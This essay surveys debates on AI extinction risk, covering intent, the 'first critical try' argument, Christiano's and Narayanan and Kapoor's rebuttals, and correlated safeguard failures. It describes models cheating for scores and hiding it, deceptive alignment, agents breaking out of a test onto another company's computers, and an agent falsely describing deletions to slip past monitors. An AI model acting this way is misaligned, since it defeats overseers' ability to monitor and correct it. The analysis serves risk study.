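Russell's imaginary cancer-curing system doesn't aim to cause extinction, but its plan includes giving people tumours. Philosophers distinguish harm that an agent chooses as a means from harm that it foresees as a side effect. The tumours are a means, because the system's drug trial can't go ahead without them. If the system also knowingly poisoned rivers while making the drugs, the poisoning would be a side effect. The system acts without malice in both cases, although many people would say it gave people the tumours intentionally.

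Harm done as a means tends to stop once it has served its purpose, while a side effect continues for as long as the activity that produces it. If an AI attacked people because they could switch it off, an example of the instrumental reasoning behind Bostrom's thesis, it would have little reason to hunt down people who could never reach the switch. But if a system kept covering farmland with power stations and data centres, people in remote valleys would eventually run out of food too, even if nothing targeted them.

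Humans have driven other species extinct without intending to. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early nineteenth century. Hunters wanted meat and money, settlers wanted farmland, and neither needed the species to disappear. The last known bird died in a zoo in 1914. The pigeons were numerous and widely spread, two of the things that protect people according to the RAND analysis, but they had no way to organise a response. The comparison is therefore worrying only if an AI could first take that ability away from humans.

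Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it. The AI could then take as long as it liked over any plan, and delay would no longer help the survivors. The reply assumes that an AI gains lasting control in the first place, which is the hardest step, but it does show that the obstacles RAND describes depend on people still being able to act.

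So whether extinction requires intent depends on what "intend" means. If it means wanting people dead, the claim is probably false, because a powerful system could destroy what people need to live while pursuing something else. If it also covers a system that foresees the deaths and carries on, the claim is much more plausible. But that definition includes Russell's cancer system, and most people who think catastrophe needs no ill intent would then agree with the claim. Vermeer's position allows for this overlap, since he thinks developers might unintentionally create an AI with all four necessary properties.

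None of the arithmetic about survivors applies to a permanent loss of human influence, which people could suffer while remaining numerous and healthy.

### Competition, negligence and structure

Suppose two companies are racing to release a new model. Each would like another month of testing but expects to lose its customers if it waits. Both release early, and one of the models causes a disaster. Neither company wanted this, but it would be odd to call the disaster a pure accident, since both knew they were cutting back on safety.

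Critch and Russell dealt with such cases in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms on the scale of a whole society. They sorted the harms largely by who is accountable, and arrived at six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility, where many parties contribute and no one of them is mainly responsible.
- "Bigger than expected", where a system has a larger effect than its creators foresaw.
- "Worse than expected", where the creators foresaw a large effect but expected it to be good.
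- Wilful indifference, where the creators know about a harmful side effect and go ahead anyway.
- Criminal weaponisation, where criminals use AI to do harm.
- State weaponisation, where governments use it in conflict or repression.

Only the last two involve people who set out to do harm. The hospitals' ordering loop would be a small case of diffused responsibility. The race between the two companies could be wilful indifference if the managers understood the danger, or "worse than expected" if they believed the model was ready. Negligence falls into several types because it depends on what people knew and should have known.

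In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that the usual division into accidents and misuse focuses too much on the last step before the harm. They add a third category, structural risk, which arises from the way a technology changes the situation people are in. Suppose AI made it easy to find a rival's hidden missiles. Each country might then fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack, and be tempted to strike first. Better engineering would not remove the temptation, because the technology would already be working perfectly. Replacing a leader might not help either, if the new one had the same fears.

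A war that began this way would still start with a deliberate order. Chin classifies geopolitical risk as unintentional because the instability is a by-product of the race to build AI. That is a reasonable way to describe the race, but it is strange to call the attack itself unintentional. Intent and structure can both cause the same catastrophe, so anyone who asks whether it was intentional has to say which step they mean.

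The AI researcher Toby Walsh shares many of RAND's doubts but draws a different conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises his ranking of five scenarios. He thinks an engineered pandemic would face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing quickly, and that the remaining nuclear weapons could kill roughly half of humanity. He considers a slow unravelling of society most probable, through job losses, misinformation, polarisation and the replacement of human relationships. Nobody needs to intend that outcome, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly doesn't establish that most of the danger depends on intent.

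### How published risks divide by intent

The largest collection that classifies AI risks by intent is the AI Risk Repository, which according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the harm is unexpected. In the first edition, roughly a third of the risks were intentional, another third were unintentional, and the intent was unclear in the rest. Russell's cancer system would count as intentional under this definition because it expects the tumours, so the intentional third is not the share of risks caused by malicious people.

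Chin compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent. Chin classes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional, and gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict as unintentional. Sudden loss of control is "variable", because it requires an AI competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan but does not require the AI to intend the disaster. Chin chose the six because people often discuss them and because each has a different combination of features, so these counts can't be used to estimate what share of catastrophic risks are intentional.

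A review by the AIxrisks project looked for complete routes to an existential outcome. RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report, says that the researchers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 works, from which they drew 95 scenarios in eight families. It groups 60 scenarios as AI taking control of the future, one as power ending up with a few people, and three as AI increasing people's power to destroy. The other 31 are unaccounted for, so the breakdown is not reliable enough to support a ratio.

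The groups would not separate intended from unintended harm even if the numbers added up. The first includes both seizures of power by AI and a gradual handover by people, and the second includes both a totalitarian regime and inequality caused by job losses. The AIxrisks researchers caution that the number of scenarios in a family doesn't show how likely they are. The quality of the works matters as well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support.

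Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of risk. The experts did not think that deliberate attacks were much more likely to cause catastrophe than competition between developers. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which are mostly deliberate, and at 16.6 per cent for competition, where the harm is mostly unintended. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for dangerous capabilities, a category that MIT Sloan describes as covering both misuse and misalignment. The study counted more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, so its figures are weak evidence about extinction.

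## The view that there is only one attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong, as they did with boilers and aircraft. Some people think this method will stop working for AI when it matters most, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again. Their argument does not depend on whether anyone intends harm.

### From existential risk to the first critical try

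In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) stated the general principle: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He contrasted existential risks with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, which have happened often enough for people to learn how to deal with them. People have to foresee an existential risk and pay to prevent it before anything has gone wrong. One of his examples was a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal, much like the pi-calculating machine he described later.

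The principle is hard to dispute for extinction. It also covers a permanent loss of human influence, because the survivors could not use what they had learned, even if they understood exactly what they had done wrong. Bostrom allowed that people can sometimes learn about larger events from smaller ones, as scientists use small meteor impacts to help estimate the danger from big ones. He thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

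Twenty years later, Yudkowsky made this principle the centre of his case about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that practically all of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He doesn't think alignment is impossible. He expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, they would work out which ideas were sound within a century. He also thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

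Yudkowsky treats the deadline as a separate problem from having only one attempt. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to. He thinks humanity faces both problems, and that either one alone would be a terrible challenge.

People can face a deadline and still have more than one attempt. If an asteroid will arrive in ten years, they may have time to send several missions to deflect it and learn from each one. But if their only defence is a shield close to Earth that nobody can test until the asteroid arrives, they have a single attempt, however early they finish building it.

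Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the development of AI into "Before", when AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone, and "After", when it is. In a review of the book, Adler calls alignment potentially "one-strike-and-you're-out". He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve alignment with enough do-overs, as the pioneers of flight eventually built aircraft they could control. In 2026 Yudkowsky defended the argument at length, complained that people kept misreading phrases such as "one shot", and suggested the name "irretrievability problem" instead.

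### The argument step by step

1. At some level of capability, AI systems could kill everyone, or permanently take away people's power, if they tried.
2. Developers can safely test their methods of alignment only on systems below that level.
3. Conditions change when systems cross the level, in ways that may cause the methods to fail.
4. A severe enough failure above the level ends all further attempts.

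The methods must therefore work the first time anyone relies on them, in conditions where nobody has tried them. Yudkowsky also claims that people are not on course to manage this.

The limit on testing comes from the way developers train AI. They let a system act, score the results and adjust it. The MIRI essay points out that they can't correct a system this way after it has killed everyone. They have to train it where failures are harmless and hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations where failures would be lethal.

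Much of the argument depends on how much conditions change. One reason to expect a large change is that a system above the level has an option it never had before. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this to choosing someone for a powerful position. Giving a candidate power in a board game while they know you are watching would teach you nothing about whether they would abuse real power. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2026 that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a patient thief would also repay the ten.

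Another reason is that some problems may not exist in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's example is a system that pretends to be better aligned than it is. He says that, knowing nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears after about half of the other alignment problems. The other half would then first appear in systems that could already hide them. His figure is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. If deception came after nine-tenths of the other problems, developers would see nearly all of those problems before their systems could hide them.

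Researchers could try to create the dangerous situation artificially, for instance by convincing an AI in a simulation that it really could overthrow its developers. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, accepts that this is possible. But the AI's state of mind might be different when the opportunity was real, and anyone who assumes otherwise is relying on an untested theory of AI minds. If the AI had by then designed smarter successors, the theory would also have to cover minds that the researchers had never studied. Yudkowsky thinks such experiments could help, but researchers would have to predict which problems will appear later, reproduce them faithfully in weak systems and find solutions that still work in strong ones.

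### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Critics replied that people can learn from weaker systems, repair a system after releasing it, and adapt as AI gradually improves. In 2026, Yudkowsky answered with three historical cases in which people had such advantages and still failed.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio in case they needed to make changes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how the battery charged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have corrected the mistake. NASA never regained contact.

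Yudkowsky uses Viking to show that a means of correction can itself fail. The radio link made some errors repairable, but once it broke, the lander was too far away for anyone to reach. Similarly, a developer may plan to retrain or switch off an AI that misbehaves, but the plan works only while the AI still accepts retraining and the switch still works. However, a rehearsal on a copy of the lander might have caught the error, so Viking may be better evidence of the harm one careless update can do than of an unavoidable danger.

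NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of 813 million dollars and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators never recovered the spacecraft, but their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA had experience from earlier missions, had test chambers on Earth and understood the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but no test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

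Yudkowsky uses the loss of Mars Observer to answer people who expect tests on weaker AI to be enough. He argues that without NASA's preparation the mission would have failed much earlier. The preparation got the spacecraft nearly all the way to Mars, but the remaining difference between the tests and the flight was enough to destroy it. He expects a much larger difference between today's AI and superintelligence, and he thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

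France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, in 1929. It defended the Ardennes, a hilly forest, more lightly. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell within weeks.

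The invasion was gradual in that one division crossed the border after another. The French could learn from the first division, but they could not build new forts before the next one came. They could recover from a lost battle, but losing the war did not let them start again from 1929. Yudkowsky compares this to founding a shoe company. The founders can replace a bad shoe design, but they usually run out of money before they can start a second company.

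He also uses France's experience to explain why past lessons can mislead. The French had learned a great deal from the First World War, and their forts would have served them well in it. But they were also confident in some lessons that were wrong by 1940.

One objection to his account of the Line is that, as military historians often explain, France built it to channel a German attack north through Belgium, where the French and their allies could meet it with their best forces. On that reading, the forts served their purpose, and the failure was in how commanders deployed the armies behind them. This makes the Line a weaker example of a defence that collapsed in its first real test, but the comparison still applies, since the forts were part of a plan for defending France that failed as a whole. French war games had suggested that an attack through the Ardennes could succeed, but the high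 command disregarded the results.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book relies on a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung that is. The review replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest the world works this way.

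One commenter on the review responded that continuous progress would not remove the problem. However smoothly AI improves, people can study only the failures they survive, and what they learn must still hold for failures that would kill them.

Some of this dispute comes from older writings that present two claims together. MIRI's 2022 essay predicts fast gains in capability and warns that they could break many safety measures at once, but it lists this as a separate difficulty from the first critical try. In 2026 Yudkowsky explicitly denied that the one-attempt argument requires an instant takeover, which is partly why he chose the slow German advance as an example.

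He is right that the argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. A burglar who gets slightly better every week still opens a particular safe for the first time on a single night. Similarly, an AI's abilities could grow smoothly while its chance of defeating people went from negligible to high.

The speed of progress still affects how strong the argument is. If progress is smooth, the last system that developers can safely test may closely resemble the first one that could defeat them, and they may have had months to study the earlier system. If progress jumps, they would be relying on tests of a much weaker system. Smooth progress also makes it more likely that an AI will try to take over too early and fail, which would reveal the danger. People who expect sudden jumps therefore have more reason to fear that there is only one attempt, though people who expect gradual progress can consistently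 fear it too.

### What Yudkowsky concedes and denies

Several critics, including Carlsmith and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, have stressed how much people can learn from non-fatal failures. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn a great deal from earlier systems, but he denies that they will learn enough, in time, for the first attempt to succeed. He also says opponents are wrong to claim that he ever expected anyone to prove an AI safe by mathematics alone.

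He concedes that some mistakes with a superintelligent system might be survivable, and that people may find clever ways to improve their chances, such as having several powerful AIs keep one another in check. He doubts that this would work, because the AIs might do better by cooperating and leaving humans out. But his main point is that such a plan would be part of the one attempt, so if it failed, people would not get to try a different one.

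Both sides think that experiments on weaker systems are useful and that some later failure could be final. They disagree about how much those experiments reveal about systems above the dangerous level, and historical analogies can't settle that question.

### From one attempt to probable failure

Having only one attempt does not make failure likely. When two countries fight a war that neither can repeat, one of them often wins. Germany had one attempt at invading France in 1940 and succeeded. To win, France needed to make fewer serious mistakes than Germany, which is difficult but much easier than making none.

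The number of attempts matters most when each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a method of alignment has a 5 per cent chance of working. Twenty independent attempts would give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, even if people learned nothing in between. If the method had a 90 per cent chance of working, a second attempt would raise the chance of success only to 99 per cent. A single attempt would then carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which is appalling but does not make extinction likely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively. To support a figure that high, they need to claim that alignment is very hard as well as that there is only one attempt.

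An AI that tried to take over might also have only one chance, since people could switch it off if it failed. But if people kept building AI after defeating one system, a later system could try again, and people would have to stop every attempt.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Comparing AI to the historical cases assumes that the AI would succeed. A silent spacecraft is lost and a conquered country can't refight the same war, but people disagree about whether humanity would be equally helpless after a failure of alignment. An AI might fail by cheating on its tasks or behaving erratically, without trying to take control, and people could survive and correct many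 failures of that kind.

The cases are also all failures. The *Non-review* points out that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors that ran safely or the spacecraft that returned. Viking 1 itself landed safely and worked for six years. Disasters show that careful people can fail when they have only one chance, but estimating how often they fail would require counting the successes too.

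Even a real change in conditions may not matter. A commenter on the *Non-review* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Moving it changes many things about its surroundings, but few that affect how it runs. Supporters of the one-attempt argument therefore need to show that an alignment method depends on something that changes at the dangerous level. The billion-dollar loan suggests one possibility, that a system behaves well only because misbehaving would not yet benefit it. That would be a serious problem if training produced such a system, but the analogy doesn't show that training would do so.

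Yudkowsky replies that engineers in unforgiving fields such as spaceflight start with a design that should work according to established science, rather than picking a design and waiting for somebody to show why it would fail. Even then, they often lose the spacecraft. He thinks an aerospace engineer would refuse to make a contagious virus that stopped people ageing, however carefully the work was done, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. He compares AI developers to alchemists or, more charitably, to the metallurgists who recorded which recipes made good alloys long before anyone understood their crystal structure. Those recipes did eventually produce reliable metal, but the metallurgists could throw away a bad batch and make another.

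## The view that mistakes can be caught and corrected

So far, AI developers have been able to discard a bad model and train another, as metallurgists did with bad alloys. Some people expect this to remain possible for long enough to make a difference, though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some of them think AI could well end human control, but expect people to have many survivable failures to learn from first. Others think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that society will deal with accidents as they happen.

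### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made modern chatbots possible, and founded the Alignment Research Center. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answered Yudkowsky's essay of the same year. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often slides from the first claim to the second.

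Part of his case rests on how developers train AI. They keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow, rather than jumping from a weak system to a far stronger one, so each system resembles one they have already studied. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waits for a chance to attack, because training rewards impressive work and so weeds out systems that hold back. Before any AI could invent a technology that let it overpower humanity, developers would have seen an earlier one do something slightly less impressive.

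Motives are easier to hide than abilities. Christiano himself writes that, above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. Training would therefore not remove a deceptive system that did excellent work.

This is close to Yudkowsky's worry that many alignment problems will first appear in systems that can already hide them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the order in which the problems appear affects the odds less than it seems to. He argues that failing to solve deception would be fatal by itself, while solving it would let researchers see the other problems and work on them. His reply assumes that they will still have time to do so.

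He also thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to greatly speed up alignment research as well. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* doubts that people could easily stop at that stage, because a system that can do research by itself may be only a short step from one that is much more competent than humans. In that case, progress could be gradual and predictable until a final jump.

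Several researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, since models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. In work on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, researchers deliberately set up small experiments in which a real model misbehaves, then test remedies on it.

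Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. But he says they are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. A remedy that works on today's models may not work on a model whose answers people can't check.

### How AI could gain a decisive advantage

Joe Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He notes that one attempt can be enough if people can first practise in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, as engineers did for the Moon landing. Anyone who argues that the critical try is frightening has to show that AI developers can't practise in this way.

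Carlsmith ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which here means that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Once AI has this advantage, people depend on it not making the attempt. He distinguishes four forms:

- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- Coordinated: a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
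- Short-term correlated: people would lose power if enough agents sought it within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlated: people would lose power if enough agents sought it over a long period, again without coordinating.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a unilateral advantage and should try to. They would need to keep power widely spread and keep improving their defences, so that the rest of the world could always stop any single agent. But those defences may depend on AI. A company facing a superhuman hacker may need a superhuman AI to protect it, and another AI to check work that its staff can't understand. Each agent then restrains the others, but relying on them for defence can make them strong enough as a group that they might be able to defeat the people they serve.

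People could respond by making it harder for agents to cooperate, for example by denying them unmonitored communication. They could also do some of the defensive work with ordinary software, whose behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith thinks preventing cooperation could be an important defence against systems only somewhat smarter than people, but he expects it to be difficult with much smarter ones.

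Cutting communication between agents would not prevent a correlated failure. A war or natural disaster might give many agents a better chance of success at once, and one agent's visible attempt might prompt others to try too. Escapes are easier for people to handle when they are further apart. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins, but they may not have if the escapes are three days apart.

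According to Carlsmith, people have some influence over whether a critical try ever happens. Whether one does depends largely on how much power people give AI agents and whether those agents can act together.

### Two meanings of "one try"

Another objection is that "one try" is ambiguous. It might mean that the first general AI system will kill everyone if it is misaligned, but current systems are already fairly general, and people have survived their faults. It might instead mean that a later system will overpower humanity, but critics say that system would be the last of many tries, not the first. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he counts from the first system above the dangerous level, however many weaker ones came before it.

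The phrase might instead mean that nobody can reverse the decision to use AI widely. Once companies depend on AI, withdrawing it could be as hard as withdrawing the internet. Critics reply that most useful technologies are hard to withdraw, so this gives no special reason to fear AI.

People can often repair a technology that they can't withdraw. Engineers fix flaws in the internet every day without switching it off. Similarly, even if the medicine company has let its clerks go and can't manage without its filing agent, it can still replace a faulty version with a better one. Its managers must be able to tell which version is better and still have the power to make the change.

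### How learning can go with high risk

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026, gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto on 9 November. He said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript in Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

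He says any probability is a subjective opinion, because no model or set of past cases could supply one. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because developers won't go that fast, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Paul Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Much of his warning is old, though this description makes it sound like a change of mind. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated the expected loss from AI at about 10 per cent of the future's value, and more if AI came soon. In 2022 he wrote that powerful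 AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks Christiano's present account is close to what he might have said in 2016, apart from its timing.

Christiano has long thought that people could learn about alignment from experiments, but he has not assumed that they would learn enough simply by building AI. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, quotes him as writing in 2016 that developers might build a general AI without learning anything that made alignment more approachable. His 2022 essay explains that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. If an aircraft crashes, for example, nobody will buy that model until the manufacturer fixes it. But a company can sell a valuable AI product without having solved alignment, so it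 may not face the same pressure until it is too late. Christiano thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists.

Learning from mistakes also takes time. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj reports the board member's view that if AI took over AI research completely, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. Suppose researchers need six months to find a flaw, understand it and test a repair. They could do this 18 times in nine years but only once in six months. AI might make each round faster, as Christiano expected in 2022, but researchers would then have to rely on AI to judge whether the repairs had worked.

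Some repairs make the problem harder to see. Wiblin, summarising the lectures, explains that current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Developers who see fewer violations may wrongly think they have fixed the problem. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

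Paul Christiano expected AI to fail in survivable ways first. One such failure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports his view that such incidents have done very little harm, but that similar behaviour by much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. Even then, as thezvi points out, a system might stop once it had its score, or people might notice the problem in time.

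People also have to be free to stop when they find a serious fault. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano worries that a company might build a very powerful model, delay its release for safety reasons and then have it stolen. If a less careful rival had a copy, the company would find it much harder to keep delaying the release. He therefore wants developers to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

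His near-term estimates have changed less clearly than the headlines suggest. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. In November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, which could still be close to his September figure. His view of the pace of AI progress has shifted more. Infobae reports that he first put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at a half, then raised it to about two-thirds within two months.

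Christiano has low confidence in the data on which he based that change. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish their results. His argument that faster progress leaves less time to learn is sound, but outsiders have much less evidence for judging how fast progress will be.

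### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. But they point out that after a technology is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.

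Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they understand as the ability to change one's surroundings and which therefore depends on access as well as intelligence. They would control AI by limiting each system to the permissions it needs, monitoring its actions and installing automatic cut-offs, as well as by trying to give it the right goals. They expect that a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If so, a system that took instructions as literally as Russell's imaginary cancer-curing machine would fail long before anyone allowed it to work with patients.

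Some harm would still get through, so Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. The medicine company can't foresee every mistaken command, but it can keep copies of its records offline. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because a failure at one of those companies could then affect everyone.

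The incidents of 2026 most seriously challenge the idea that AI will gain access only as it earns trust. The agents in OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face's computers, which nobody had judged them reliable enough to use. A capable system may therefore be able to defeat restrictions on its access. The essay also treats catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative. An attack on another company for the sake of a test is far from a catastrophe, but it makes one part of that scenario less speculative.

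Slow adoption may also give less protection than the essay suggests. Hospitals and banks might take many years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use its own system for AI research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Patel summarises Christiano as saying that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans little chance of competing with or controlling it.

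The incidents do not undermine the claim that capability and economic effect can grow at different speeds. Infobae reports Christiano's example of a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now do about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Yet Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this kind of gap. The small scale of the harm so far also fits their view, although it doesn't show what more capable agents would do.

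Their essay describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem that developers should deal with both before and after release. On that approach, an agent that breaks out of a test is a reason for stronger isolation and closer monitoring. This advice is sensible while people can still build barriers that contain such agents.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Both groups agreed that if someone built and deployed a strong form of general AI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Much of their dispute with Christiano is therefore about how soon such a system could arrive. Better isolation, monitoring and security would be useful on either view.

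### Safeguards that fail together

Neither Christiano nor Narayanan and Kapoor expect one perfect safeguard. Safety engineers often combine several imperfect ones, an approach called defence in depth, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safety methods are likely to fail together.

Suppose the medicine company has three safeguards against harmful deletions. It has trained its agent to refuse them, a second AI reads the agent's plans, and a manager approves each request. Each safeguard misses 100 harmful deletions in every 1,000. If the misses are independent, the number that get past all three is

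1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Now suppose that the second AI and the manager both rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do. In 50 of the 1,000 cases the agent wants to make the deletion and describes it falsely, so all three safeguards fail together. In the other 950 cases each safeguard misses 50, independently of the others. The number that get through is

50 + 950 × (50/950)³ ≈ 50

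Each safeguard still misses 100 deletions in 1,000, but about 50 times as many deletions as before get past all three. The company would not see this difference if it tested the safeguards one at a time.

A fourth safeguard that relied on the same description would stop almost none of those 50 deletions. A crude automatic limit that ignored the description and worked only half the time would stop about 25. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others. In their example, ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

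Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. The techniques include training on human feedback and debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability and deception that begins early in a model's development. Another is that developers won't accept the extra cost or lower performance that safety requires, which might lead them to drop several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though the overlap varies a lot.

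Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real safeguards would fail together. It also covers only methods of training and designing AI, leaving out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently. Whether a monitor is independent depends on how people build it. If the medicine company used a copy of its filing agent to watch the original, both might overlook the same danger, and they might even cooperate, as Carlsmith fears.

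Resilience can add a layer of protection that depends less on the other safeguards. With offline copies, the company could restore its records whether the agent had lied, the monitor had broken or the manager had been careless. But someone has to be free to use those copies. Resilience therefore protects much better against accidents that leave people in control than against the takeover Christiano describes, in which people could no longer decide what to rebuild.

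## The view that control can be lost slowly and for good

Monitoring a model, keeping offline copies and replacing a faulty version all depend on people being able to act on the faults they find. Some writers think people could lose that ability gradually, over years or decades, without any single system failing.

### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. In one, AI systems seek influence and eventually take it. The other is less conspicuous and begins with a measurement problem. A police force can count reported crimes far more easily than all crimes. If it trains an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes, the system may prevent burglaries, or it may discourage victims from reporting them.

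*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about. Human officials game their targets too, but according to the critique, the scenario also assumes that machine learning favours easily measured goals much more strongly than human institutions do. On that assumption, society would keep getting better at hitting its targets long after this had stopped doing people any good. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", Christiano expects AI systems to become steadily better at manipulation through trial and error, until human reasoning can't compete and people lose any real ability to steer society.

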